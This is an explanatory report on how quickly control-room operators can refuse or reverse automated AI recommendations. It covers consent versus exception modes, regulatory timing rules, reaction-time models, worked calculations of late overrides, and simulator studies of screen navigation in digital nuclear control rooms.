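# Operator Reaction Time and the Design of Override Interfaces for AI Recommendations in Control Rooms

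## Control rooms, AI recommendations and the time to refuse them

An override interface is the part of a control system that lets a human operator refuse, stop or undo an automated action. It can be a single red button or a series of screens. The choice matters most in control rooms, where a few people run a power station, an electricity grid, a chemical plant or a sector of airspace. An operator there may have minutes, sometimes only seconds, before an automated action takes effect or becomes irreversible.

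Control rooms have used automation for decades, most of it following fixed rules, such as holding a tank at a set level or shutting down a reactor above a set temperature. An AI recommendation, by contrast, is an action that a learned or model-based system proposes to the operator, or will carry out unless someone stops it. The action might be to switch off a pump or route power around an overloaded line, and the operator sometimes has good reason to refuse it.

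### From panels to screens

Most of an operator's work is watching. A nuclear plant crew monitors steam flow, pressures and water levels, and occasionally starts a pump or lines up a set of valves. Grid operators watch line loads and voltages, and act mainly through circuit breakers, which are switches big enough to disconnect a transmission line. Air traffic controllers watch the positions of aircraft and instruct pilots.

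In older plants, the equipment for this work covered the walls. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described such rooms in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002), a report on what replaced them. Operators worked on their feet and "walked the boards". Every gauge, alarm and switch was spatially dedicated, meaning it was always visible and in the same place. An experienced operator could scan the wall and spot a wrong pattern with little effort.

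Panels are also rigid and take up large surfaces, as Thomas, Sugibayashi and colleagues point out. Soft controls, which an operator works through on-screen software instead of a wired switch, need less room but can make it harder to find things and to coordinate a crew. Savchenko, Medema and colleagues, in *Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs. Digital Control Rooms*, similarly worry that operators who once relied on large alarm panels now sit at personal workstations, look at their own screens and interact less. Even so, according to the NRC, the new reactor designs now coming to it will probably have fully digital control rooms.

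A screen can show only a small part of a plant at once. The 2002 report describes information systems with thousands of display pages, and in an interview for its second volume, NRC researchers asked about one system with over 1,100 displays, which operators called up with a light pen and a keyboard. Nearly all of those pages are out of sight at any moment. Researchers call this the keyhole effect, because the operator sees the plant as if through a keyhole. To see or operate anything else, the operator must find and open another page, which is an interface management task, meaning work on the interface rather than on the plant. Access also becomes serial, because a screen offers only a few switches at a time instead of all at once, as a wall panel does.

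Careful design can relieve much of this. In *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room*, Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues (2024) surveyed the operators of a Finnish nuclear unit that started up in 2023 with a fully digital control room, and 26 of the 30 replied. They were broadly satisfied, and did not see the keyhole effect or the extra work of navigation as a major problem. The reactor operator, turbine operator and shift supervisor each have a dedicated workstation, with more screens than originally planned, and three large displays give everyone an overview. But the survey covered normal operation, which does not include having to refuse a recommendation within half a minute.

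### Consent and exception

Automation can act on an AI recommendation in two ways. Under management by consent, it acts only after the operator agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace the word "exception" to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked departures from the average. In the 1970s engineers applied the idea to machines, with a computer in the assistant's place. One of them, Thomas Sheridan, drew up a ten-level list of ways to divide control between a human supervisor and a subordinate system. At level 5 the system carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, while at level 6 it does so automatically unless the supervisor vetoes it within a limited time.

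Nuclear engineers have a shorter scale. The NRC's current review guidance, O'Hara and Fleger's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), has five levels: manual, shared, operation by consent, operation by exception, and autonomous. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the clearest control-room definitions, for software that leads operators through plant procedures. Under operation by consent, the operator approves each block of automated steps, for example by pressing an "Execute" button. Under operation by exception, the software announces an action and performs it unless the operator rejects it within a defined time, called the veto window.

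The term "operation by exception" is not used quite consistently. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) uses it for automation that does everything until particular circumstances arise, after which operators must approve the critical decisions. For those decisions, this is really consent. Comparisons between systems should therefore be based on what happens when the operator does not respond, rather than on the label.

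In a fictional chemical plant, for example, two pumps drive cooling water around a reaction vessel. A machinery-monitoring system detects strong vibration on pump B, classifies it as a failing bearing and recommends stopping the pump before it breaks. But a technician is working on that vibration sensor this morning, so the reading is probably false. The operator on shift knows about this work, but the system's data doesn't include it. If pump B is stopped, the vessel will slowly overheat.

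Under management by consent, a banner reading "Stop pump B, bearing failure likely" appears at the top of the operator's screen. If the operator clicks "accept", the software sends the stop command and the pump runs down. If the operator rejects the recommendation, the banner disappears and the pump keeps running. If the operator is on the phone and does neither, the banner stays and the pump also keeps running.

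Under management by exception, the same banner shows a countdown of, say, 30 seconds. The operator can keep the pump running by rejecting the recommendation in that time. If the operator is on the phone and misses the countdown, the software stops the pump and the vessel loses half its cooling.

| What the operator does | Result under consent | Result under exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts | Pump B stops | Pump B stops |
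| Rejects in time | Pump B keeps running | Pump B keeps running |
| Does nothing | Pump B keeps running | Pump B stops |

Only the bottom row differs, but it covers many real situations. The operator may be away from the desk, busy with another alarm, unsure, or halfway through a rejection when the countdown ends.

Neither default is always safe. If the bearing really had been failing and the operator had not responded, a system that waits for consent would have let pump B run until it was wrecked. O'Hara and colleagues hold that people should in general be able to stop automation and take over from it, but they accept that some actions should be automated because people cannot perform them reliably in the time available, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

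In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly favoured management by consent, where the automation acts only if the pilot approves. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference moved towards management by exception, where the automation acts unless the pilot vetoes it, when time pressure and workload were high and when the task was less critical. The shift for less critical tasks is reassuring, but the shift under high workload is less so, because busy pilots have the least attention to spare for a veto.

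The operator can reject the recommendation until the stop command goes out, in which case the pump keeps running and nothing needs to be corrected. After that, the operator can only reverse the action, by stopping or undoing it. Reversal usually takes more work, because someone has to restart pump B, wait for it to come up to speed and deal with a vessel that has warmed up in the meantime. Some actions, such as releasing gas through a vent stack, cannot be reversed at all. The operator also cannot always take over by hand. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes an instrument landing that demands more precision than a human pilot can deliver, so the crew has to correct the automation by giving it further instructions.

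Reversal comes up under consent too, whenever somebody accepts a recommendation and then thinks better of it.

### From noticing to acting

Simple reaction time is a poor guide to how long an override takes. It is the fraction of a second a person needs to press a button when they are waiting for a known light with a finger already in place. Thirty seconds sounds generous by comparison, but the operator at the fictional plant is not waiting for the banner and does not know beforehand what it will recommend or whether there will be any reason to object.

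The 2002 NRC report divides an operator's main work into monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. In plain terms, these are noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. For pump B, noticing means looking up from another job and seeing the banner. Understanding means reading which pump it concerns and on what grounds, remembering the technician, and perhaps opening the vibration trend to see whether the reading jumped when work on the sensor began. Deciding means weighing the risk of a wrecked pump against the risk of a hot vessel. The operator reaches for a control only after these three steps.

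These stages make up the time required for an override, while the plant's state and the length of the veto window determine the time available.

Problems can arise at any stage. Olson observes that pilots who have detected an error must still work out what kind of problem it is and which correction will fix it, and that they often do not understand how the automation works or how they can correct it. Dekker and Woods describe a trade-off in the decision to intervene. A supervisor who gathers more evidence judges more accurately, but the situation may worsen in the meantime until intervention is difficult or impossible. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the automatic process was doing. The supervisors often let anomalies escalate because they were unsure whether a manual correction would interfere with one the automation was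 already making.

Those supervisors lost their time understanding and deciding, so a better button would have helped them little. The layout of the override control doesn't directly affect either stage. It does affect the last stage, acting, where designers can add or remove whole screens.

### A rejection in five steps

Suppose that the software at the fictional plant handles refusal as follows. The banner has an "accept" button and no "reject" button. To reject the recommendation, the operator has to

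1. open the advice panel, a separate page that lists all current recommendations;
2. open the item about pump B;
3. choose "reject";
4. type a reason;
5. confirm in a dialogue box.

An operator can accept a recommendation with one click on the banner. Under management by exception, acceptance requires no click, and the countdown keeps running while the operator types.

Each of these steps has a sensible purpose. A separate panel keeps the main display uncluttered. Typed reasons give the engineers a record of where the system goes wrong. The last click is a confirmation step, a second action that the software requires before a command takes effect, and it catches slips of the mouse. But opening the panel and then the item is only navigation, and the operator could type the reason after the pump is out of danger. Oddly, the software also asks for confirmation only when the operator rejects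 a recommendation. A single stray click can accept one, which would be the worse mistake this morning.

The obvious alternative is a single-action override, which lets the operator reject a recommendation with one deliberate movement, without navigating to a control first or confirming afterwards. The banner could have a "reject" button next to "accept", and the operator could give the reason later.

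How much the difference matters depends partly on whether the longer path makes overrides late. Under management by exception it easily could, because every step uses up part of the veto window. Under consent, a slow rejection does less harm because pump B keeps running while the operator types. But delay becomes a problem again if the pump has been stopped and the operator must go through a similar series of screens to restart it.

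A longer override path may also make overrides rarer. Even an operator with plenty of time may not bother to override when one click clears the banner and overriding takes five steps and a written explanation. This could happen under consent as well as under exception. It would do no harm if only mistaken rejections were lost, but operators might also let through recommendations they rightly doubt. The NRC report gives some support for this concern, since it found operators reluctant to perform interface management tasks even when their workload was not high. However, those operators were passing up information, and it is unclear whether people would pass up a refusal in the same way.

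No known experiment with control-room operators has compared rejecting AI advice in a single action with rejecting it through several screens. The case for either design therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence from simulators, cockpits, working control rooms and accidents.

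## How much time an operator has, and what each screen takes from it

Whether an override comes in time is a matter of subtraction. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which an override still works. What remains of it after the time required is the margin:

margin = time available − time required

Suppose an automated system is filling a tank by mistake. An alarm sounds when the tank is 60% full. The level rises by half a percentage point a second, and the tank overflows at 90%. The operator has 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 seconds to stop the inflow, assuming the inlet valve closes at once. If the valve took ten seconds to close, only 50 seconds would be left. An operator who needs 45 of the 60 seconds has 15 seconds to spare. If the override screens add another 20 seconds, the same operator is 5 seconds late.

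Analysts who estimate how often people fail at such tasks divide the time more finely. *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, a trade-press article in Fire Engineering, gives their terms. The system time window runs from the shutdown of the reactor to the outcome the crew has to prevent. Subtracting the delay before the operators get a cue leaves the time available. The time required is the median response time plus the manipulation time, which is how long the action takes to carry out. Half of all operators take longer than the median to respond, so about half fail when the time available only equals the time required. A design therefore needs a margin between the two that is well above zero.

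### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators apply the subtraction to credited actions, which are those a plant's safety analysis relies on, such as an operator starting a backup pump before the core overheats. NRC's *Standard Review Plan 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016) guides the agency's reviewers and is not legally binding, but a company that departs from it has to justify the alternative.

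The company works out the time available from an analysis of how the plant behaves. It estimates the time required from a documented sequence of operator actions, broken into parts such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure and starting a pump. Then it adds a margin for uncertainty. For example, the NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible operator error. In the tank example, if the worst plausible error were opening the wrong tank's page, and backing out took 15 seconds, the margin would have to be at least 15 seconds.

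Reviewers look more closely when the situation is complex or the margin is small, for example under 30 minutes. In these cases, the company should check its time estimate by at least two methods. Operating crews then perform the action in a full simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. If the crews can't meet both limits, the company should consider automating the action.

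An appendix to the same plan, on workload and staffing, breaks the task "Start Pump A" into its parts. The operator

1. navigates to the feedwater display;
2. locates the pump;
3. verifies that it is the right one;
4. checks that the conditions for starting it are acceptable;
5. clicks on its icon to open the controls;
6. selects "on" and clicks "Enter";
7. verifies that the pump is running.

Only the sixth item sends a command to the pump. An operator at an old wall panel would also have had to find the right switch and check the conditions, but the first and fifth items exist only because the control is on a screen. An estimate that counted "start pump" as one action would leave them out.

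Operators sometimes have to leave the control room and work valves or breakers by hand, for instance after a fire. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers only these actions, but its distinction between feasible and reliable applies more widely. An action is feasible if someone can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

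An expert panel tried to estimate how much extra time operators should have beyond what a task takes in a demonstration. In one of its scenarios, two workers realigned a cooling system after a fire, which took 24 minutes in an assumed demonstration. The experts then added time for things a demonstration leaves out, such as smoke, bad radio links and slower people. Their additions averaged about half the original time, and the largest nearly doubled it. After considering further cases, the panel settled on a factor of at least 2, so a task that takes 24 minutes in a demonstration should have at least 48 minutes available. The NRC published this as an illustration and expressly did not make it a requirement. The factor shouldn't be applied to mouse clicks, which don't involve smoke or climbing stairs. But a demonstration with a prepared crew will tend to make any design look better than it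 would in practice, including a screen design.

A US industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, uses fixed times, in minutes. The American Nuclear Society published the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, in 2019 and reaffirmed it in 2024. The figures below are from the 1994 edition, as reported in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014). The standard allows less time for events that are likely to happen more often. In the figures, n is the number of separate manipulations in the action.

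| Type of event | Expected frequency per reactor-year | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total if n = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately frequent | 0.1 or more | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Infrequent | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Limiting fault | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

These times are deliberately long. According to Lee and colleagues, they are based on simulator measurements and on estimates at the 95% level, so most crews should be faster. The scope statement of the 1994 edition, reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, describes them as minimum values that a plant's design must provide before anyone may credit an operator action, not as a basis for working out how long operators actually take. The NRC accepts the standard's way of breaking up a task, but warns that the intervals were validated on analogue controls and may be inaccurate for the NRC's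 purposes.

Some countries generally give operators no credit for the first half hour. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should keep a facility within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, moderate or disable them, though it also considers some actions within that time. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, report that Korean licensing analyses assume nobody responds for 30 minutes after a break in a pipe that drains coolant from the reactor circuit. They consider this too cautious. For the American design on which those Korean plants are based, the NRC allowed credit after 10 minutes. Operators in the two countries are presumably about equally fast, so the difference reflects the analysts' caution more than reaction times.

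These rules limit how quickly a designer may assume an operator will act, though an operator is free to act sooner. The shortest total in the 1994 table is 7 minutes, so a designer who followed it could not count on an operator to save the tank in 60 seconds, let alone within a 30-second veto window. Where an overflow would be dangerous, something other than the operator has to prevent it. An override that has to work within a minute can still be well worth having, but only in addition to that protection.

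### Choosing, pointing and clicking

Minutes are too coarse for comparing one click with five, but psychologists and interface designers have formulas that work in fractions of a second.

The Hick-Hyman law, named after two psychologists who published their experiments in the early 1950s, gives the time a person takes to choose among alternatives. For n equally likely alternatives it is

choice time = a + b × log₂(n)

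The constant a covers everything that doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, such as seeing the signal and starting to move. The constant b is the extra time for each doubling of that number. If b is 0.15 seconds, a plausible value, going from two buttons to eight adds 0.3 seconds.

The law helps explain why extra screens take more time. If a designer puts 16 commands on a single page, choosing one takes a + 4b, because log₂(16) is 4. If the commands are spread over four successive pages with two options each, choosing one takes 4 × (a + b), or 4a + 4b. The choosing itself takes 4b in both layouts, but the second takes 3a longer because the operator has to look and start afresh on every page. Each page also adds time for pointing, clicking and waiting.

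People choose likely alternatives faster than unlikely ones, which puts rejection at a slight disadvantage when operators accept most recommendations. An operator who accepts 31 out of 32 has little practice at rejecting them, and if the Hick-Hyman law held exactly for single choices, rejecting would take about 0.7 seconds longer than accepting.

Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, gives the time to move a hand or a pointer to a target:

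movement time = a + b × log₂(2D ÷ W)

D is the distance to the middle of the target and W is its width. The constants again come from experiment and differ from those in the Hick-Hyman law. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds b, which is perhaps 0.1 seconds for a mouse. Making a "reject" button four times as wide therefore saves about 0.2 seconds. A large button is easier to hit and to find, but putting the button on the page the operator is already looking at saves far more time than enlarging it.

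In 1980, Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell introduced the keystroke-level model, which predicts how long a computer task takes by adding up standard times for elementary actions.

| Elementary action | Standard time in seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare mentally for the next action | 1.35 |
| Move the hand to another device | 0.4 |
| Point at something with a mouse | 1.1 |
| Press a button | 0.2 |
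| Type a character (average non-professional typist) | 0.28 |
| Wait for the computer | depends on the system |

In Card, Moran and Newell's own tests, the model's predictions were typically off by about a fifth. But the model is meant for practised users who make no mistakes and already know which steps to take. It leaves out the time spent noticing, deciding and searching. Searching can take much longer than choosing from a familiar menu, because someone who doesn't know where an item is may have to read the whole list.

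An operator may click through trend displays all day but refuse a recommendation only once a month, so refusing is what they have practised least. The model's time estimates for refusing are therefore best read as lower limits.

### One button or four screens

The filling tank can serve as a worked example. Its illustrative numbers are either standard values from the keystroke-level model or assumptions, not control-room measurements.

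In the first design, a physical stop button sits on the operator's desk. Once the operator has decided to stop the inflow, the rest takes

1.35 (think) + 0.4 (reach) + 0.2 (press) = 1.95 seconds, or about 2.

In the second design, the operator goes through the same five steps as in the rejection procedure for pump B. Four of these are screens to click through, and the other is the typed reason. If the computer takes one second to respond, each screen costs

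1.35 (think) + 1.1 (point) + 0.2 (click) + 1.0 (wait) = 3.65 seconds.

The four screens take 14.6 seconds. Giving a 20-character reason, such as "faulty level reading", adds 7.75 seconds: 0.8 to move the hand to the keyboard and back, 1.35 to think and 5.6 to type. The whole path takes 22.35 seconds, more than a third of it spent on the reason.

The second design therefore takes 20 seconds longer. The number of overrides this makes late depends on how long operators take to notice the alarm and decide. A lognormal distribution describes these times well because it has no values below zero, a peak at the lower end and a long tail of slow cases. With the median set at 30 seconds and sigma, which measures the spread, set at 0.6, about two thirds of operators take between 17 and 55 seconds, and one in twenty takes longer than 80.

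An override is late if noticing and deciding take longer than the time available minus the time for acting. With A for the time available and c for the time for acting, both in seconds, the share of late overrides is

late share = 1 − Φ( ln((A − c) ÷ 30) ÷ 0.6 )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) that lies below a given value.

The button takes 2 of the 60 seconds, which leaves the operator 58 seconds to notice and decide. The natural logarithm of 58 ÷ 30 is 0.66, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.10. The share of the bell curve above that value is the share of overrides that come too late, about 14%. The screens take 22 seconds, which leaves 38. The same steps give 0.39, and 35% of overrides come too late.

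The 20 extra seconds thus raise the late share by 21 percentage points, or roughly one point per second, though the effect of each second varies. The first one added to the two-second design makes about 0.6% of overrides late. The last one, which brings the total to 22, makes about another 1.6% late, because the latest moment at which an operator can decide and still be on time now falls when many operators are just making up their minds. A screen that makes few overrides late on a short path can therefore make more of them late on a long one.

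Navigation can also be slower than in the model. In one simulator experiment, a navigation step took 29.67 seconds. With that figure instead of 22 seconds, 49% of overrides would be late.

Even with the button, 14% of operators respond too late. They need more than 58 seconds to notice and decide, and no change to the override control would help them.

### If navigating and deciding affect each other

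There is good reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that navigating is a separate block of time, with a fixed length and no effect on noticing and deciding. Petermeier, Faßmann and Beck (2016), in *Method for Analyzing Operator Interactions with Computerized Interfaces*, draw on earlier NRC research to argue that navigating uses the same attention and working memory as noticing and deciding. An operator may miss a change in the plant while looking for a page, or open the wrong page while concentrating on the plant. Going through several screens also interrupts the main task, and the operator then has to remember where they left off.

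The assumption is easy to test by changing it and repeating the calculation for the tank. The table gives the share of late overrides when the operator has 60 seconds.

| Assumption about navigation | One button | Four screens and a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the same time | 14% | 35% |
| Varies from operator to operator, unrelated to deciding | 14% | 44% |
| Varies, and slow deciders are also slow navigators | 15% | 41% |
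| Makes deciding a fifth slower | 14% | 46% |
| The first two screens are part of deciding | 14% | 25% |
| The same, and the operator types a one-letter reason | 14% | 19% |

In the second and third rows, the time for acting varies as widely, in proportion, as the time for deciding. With 60 seconds available, the late share is slightly lower when the same people are slow at both, for instance because they are tired, than when the delays are unrelated. Slow navigation then mostly affects operators who would have been late anyway, while unrelated delays also make some of the quick deciders late. With 120 seconds available, linking the delays raises the late share from under 5% to about 8%, because it now usually takes two long delays together to miss the deadline.

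The fourth row is closest to what Petermeier and colleagues describe, although the figure of one fifth is a guess. The button's result doesn't change in this row because a button on the desk requires no navigation.

The last two rows favour the screens. Operators often want to see the grounds for an automated action before they override it. If they have to open the advice panel and the item about the tank anyway, those 7.3 seconds are part of deciding, and a better button would not remove them. Operators in a hurry also take shortcuts. Typing "x" instead of a proper reason saves more than 5 seconds but leaves a useless record. Together these adjustments shrink the gap between the designs from 21 percentage points to about 6.

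So screens make overrides late even without assuming independence, but the size of the effect depends on that assumption. In this example, screens add between about 6 and 33 percentage points to the share of late overrides. No row covers operators who do not navigate at all, which Petermeier and colleagues consider a real possibility when a page is tedious to reach.

### When the number of screens matters

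The operator has 60 seconds in the tank example, but other processes are faster or slower. The next table returns to the original assumptions and varies only the time available.

| Time available | Late with one button | Late with four screens and a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 99% | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 55% | 99% |
| 60 seconds | 14% | 35% |
| 120 seconds | 1% | 2% |
| 600 seconds | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

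Both designs fail when the operator has only 10 seconds, because hardly anyone notices a problem and decides what to do that quickly. The plant then needs automatic protection or a slower process. With 600 seconds, both designs succeed, though the tiny percentages in the last row shouldn't be taken literally. Operators who fail to act in ten minutes have usually missed or misunderstood the problem, which the formula does not cover, and 20 seconds of clicking is seldom the cause.

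The design of the override matters most when the available time is intermediate. The gap is widest, at about 48 percentage points, when operators have about 35 seconds, slightly more than the median operator needs to decide. This is close to the 30-second veto window for pump B. A designer who sets a veto window based on how long people typically take to decide will choose a time in the range where each screen makes a large difference.

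Operators may have little time to spare even in a long window, because harder problems take longer to judge. Suppose that 600 seconds are available but the median operator needs 300 seconds to decide, with the same sigma. Then 12.5% of overrides are late with the button and 13.7% with the screens. The screens add only 1.2 percentage points because their extra 20 seconds are a small part of the time available. The effect of the extra seconds depends on how they compare with the spread of decision times around the deadline.

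The calculation applies to vetoes under management by exception and to any reversal, but not to rejections under management by consent, which have no deadline.

Designers can also gain 20 seconds without removing screens. If the alarm went off at 50% instead of 60%, the tank's operator would have 80 seconds, and the four-screen design would be late in 14% of cases, the same as the button with the 60% alarm. A clearer display that cut the median time for noticing and deciding from 30 seconds to 20 would achieve the same. But an earlier alarm may cause more false alarms, and nobody can be sure in advance that a new display will make people think faster. Asking for the typed reason after the override saves nearly 8 seconds without either problem.

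## Simulator measurements of screen navigation

Researchers have watched operators in simulators to find out how much they navigate between screens. These simulators reproduce a control room and run on a computer model of the plant. Operators click through the same kind of screens as at work, and the researchers can record every click.

### Four clicks on the interface for each one on the plant

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of interface management tasks in a digital main control room*, studied recordings from a simulator of the APR-1400, a Korean reactor design with a fully digital control room. Fourteen runs simulated a tube rupture in a steam generator, which lets radioactive coolant escape into the steam circuit, and six simulated a blackout. A different crew handled each run while four camcorders filmed their screens and actions.

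The researchers divided the reactor and turbine operators' clicks into primary tasks, which act on the plant, such as pressing "open" on a valve, and secondary tasks, which only operate the interface. Secondary tasks included switching screens, opening a control window and ticking off a procedure step. Reactor operators performed about four secondary tasks for every primary one in both scenarios. Turbine operators also performed more secondary than primary tasks, but by a smaller margin. Switching screens was the most frequent secondary task.

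This ratio includes the ticking-off as well as navigation. The researchers also counted clicks on "enable" and "manual" as primary, although these only prepare a control for use, so a stricter count would have given a higher ratio. In the fictional rejection procedure for pump B, one of the five steps is the decision itself and the other four are spent operating the interface, which is not unusual for this control room.

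Choi and colleagues also found that operators made, on average, 2.1 times as many screen changes as the design required. Some steps of the on-screen procedure have a direct link button that opens the relevant plant screen in one click. The ratio was 1.0 for operators who used the button and 2.4 for those who went through the menus.

The comparison slightly favors the button. The researchers defined the minimum as the shortest route using every available link button, so anyone who presses the button almost always scores 1.0. Someone who goes through the menus without a wrong turn may still score 2. *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis* (Kim, Park and Presley, 2021) reports that any screen on this system is one or two changes away from the main screen. Much of the 2.4 may therefore be the normal length of the menu route. Choi and colleagues did not time the screen changes.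 At the 3.65 seconds per screen assumed for the tank, the 1.4 extra changes would add about 5 seconds where the shortest route is a single change.

Operators used the button on only 27 of 108 occasions, and the reason is less clear. Choi and colleagues recommend training and a more usable button, but they do not report asking the operators why they ignored it. Perhaps the operators used the menus out of habit. A shortcut saves no time if operators don't think of it during an emergency, and they could also overlook a quick override placed beside a familiar slow one.

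### No failures in 20 runs

No mistake in a secondary task caused a primary task to fail in any of the 20 runs. This is evidence against the idea that extra screens regularly lead operators to take wrong actions on the plant, but 20 runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. If navigation caused a failure in one run out of seven, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few simulations, and point out that operators easily recover from interface mistakes because the display shows them what has gone wrong.

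Kim and colleagues found the same result in a larger dataset from licensed operators training on the same type of reactor. The operators made mistakes, with an estimated error probability of about 1 in 190 for simple commands and 1 in 29 for controlling something that keeps changing, but Kim and colleagues traced none of these mistakes to screen navigation. They attributed this partly to the shallow menus and partly to the operators' skill, since many earlier experiments on soft controls had used students. Their definition of error also contributed, because it covers only behaviour that worsens the plant's condition or disrupts the procedure, so opening the wrong screen and quickly correcting it does not count.

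A quickly corrected navigation mistake can still matter for an override, because a 15-second detour uses up half of a 30-second veto window. The two studies are good evidence that trained crews with shallow menus rarely operate the wrong equipment because of navigation errors, but neither measured whether those crews would miss a short deadline.

Kim and colleagues found that crews took 8.2 minutes on average from the reactor's shutdown to the end of the diagnosis, compared with 5.8 minutes in an older database from analogue control rooms. They attribute the difference to the procedure software, which makes operators click off every instruction. This stops operators from skipping steps, and it also made the crews' times vary less, with a standard deviation of 35% of the mean, compared with 53% in the analogue rooms. However, the two averages come from different crews and plants, so other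 differences may have contributed.

The diagnosis times in the digital rooms fit a lognormal curve with a sigma of 0.33, much smaller than the 0.6 assumed in the tank example. Using 0.33 in that example reduces the share of late overrides to 2% with the button and 24% with the screens, but the gap between the designs hardly changes. However, a single operator's snap decision may well vary more than a crew's progress through a written procedure.

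### How soft controls go wrong

Choi and colleagues list six ways an operation on a soft control can fail, taken from earlier Korean research. The examples in the table apply them to pump B.

| Error mode | What happens | Example at pump B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation omission | The operator chooses the right operation but does not carry it out | The phone rings, and the operator never clicks "reject" |
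| Wrong object | The operator uses the wrong control | The operator rejects the advice about another pump |
| Wrong operation | The operator finds the right control but gives the wrong command | The operator clicks "accept" |
| Mode confusion | The operator gives a command that the current mode does not allow | The operator tries to restart the pump by hand while it is still in automatic mode |
| Inadequate operation | The operator does not complete the operation | The operator closes the panel before the final confirmation |
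| Delayed operation | Wrong screens and corrections add up to a late action | The operator finds the right item after the countdown has ended |

With a "reject" button on the banner, the operator cannot open the wrong item or forget a final confirmation. But if the "accept" button is next to it, the operator may be more likely to click "accept" by mistake. Mode confusion is mainly a danger in reversal, because pressing the correct button may have no effect if the operator has not first switched the automation to manual.

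Similar labels also cause mistakes. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) had participants check plant values on a simulator and attributed 27.3% of the interface-related errors to confusion about what something on the screen meant. A list of recommendations for pumps A, B and C would be prone to this kind of mistake.

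### Half a minute per navigation step

*Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces* (Ulrich and Boring, 2018) reports one of the few direct measurements of how long navigation takes. GOMS-HRA is a method for estimating how long control-room tasks take and how often people fail at them. It builds on the keystroke-level model but uses units larger than a click, such as looking for information, setting a value or using a procedure to make a decision.

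Ulrich and Boring compared two simulator studies of turbine start-ups at similar plants. One group of operators used copies of the old analogue panels, and the other used a new digital interface. An observer pressed a key whenever the crew completed a procedure step, and two researchers then assigned each timed step to one of the method's units. This gave 253 timings for the analogue panels and 179 for the digital interface.

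Steps took longer on the digital interface. The difference was statistically significant for steps that involved acting, looking for and obtaining information, or giving or receiving instructions, but not for steps that involved deciding or setting a value.

In some steps of the digital study, the operator only had to go to a particular display. GOMS-HRA had no unit for these steps, so Ulrich and Boring analysed them separately and proposed adding one. The steps took 29.67 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15.50 seconds. One such step would use nearly all of the veto window for pump B.

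The 29.67-second average is about eight times the 3.65 seconds per screen in the tank example, but the observer timed whole procedure steps, which can include reading the instruction, talking to a colleague and searching through several displays. Multiplying the average by four would therefore not give the time for a four-screen rejection. Ulrich and Boring do not report how many steps went into the average.

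A bigger problem, which Ulrich and Boring acknowledge, is that the operators had trained extensively on the analogue panels, whereas those who used the digital interface had only had a short training session on it. They argue that familiarity cannot explain the whole difference, because the delay varied between kinds of task. This argument is weak, because unfamiliar screens would slow down the search for a control and leave a decision unaffected, which is roughly the pattern they found. Instructions also took longer, which is odd because people mostly speak them. Perhaps the two groups differed in other ways as well. Ulrich and Boring call the results inconclusive and warn against using them as an argument against digital interfaces.

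In another comparison from the same laboratory, operators were faster on the digital interfaces. In August 2017 Idaho National Laboratory had one crew of three licensed operators start up a simulated turbine on three interfaces. The start-up took 42 minutes 49 seconds on the analogue panels, 38 minutes 24 seconds on two digital displays, and 34 minutes 44 seconds when the crew also had an overview display. The crew always used the interfaces in this order, so practice may have made the later runs faster, although start-ups were already routine for these operators. Because of this possible practice effect, and because familiarity favoured the analogue panels in Ulrich and Boring's data, neither comparison settles whether screens are inherently slower.

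### Keeping more in view

If navigation takes time, operators should be faster when more of the plant is on display. Nickel and Nachreiner (2007) tested this in *Evaluation of presentation of information for process control operations* with two trained student operators at a simulated distillation plant. The operators could spread the plant diagrams over two screens in one session but had only one screen for all the diagrams in the next.

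The number of screens made no difference during normal operation. But when a sieve slowly clogged or a pump failed, operators took longer to deal with the fault with one screen, or their heart rhythm showed more strain. One operator cleared the sieve faster with one screen, but under more strain. The one-screen session came second, so practice should have made it easier.

Two participants are far too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result is a reason not to judge a screen layout by normal operation alone.

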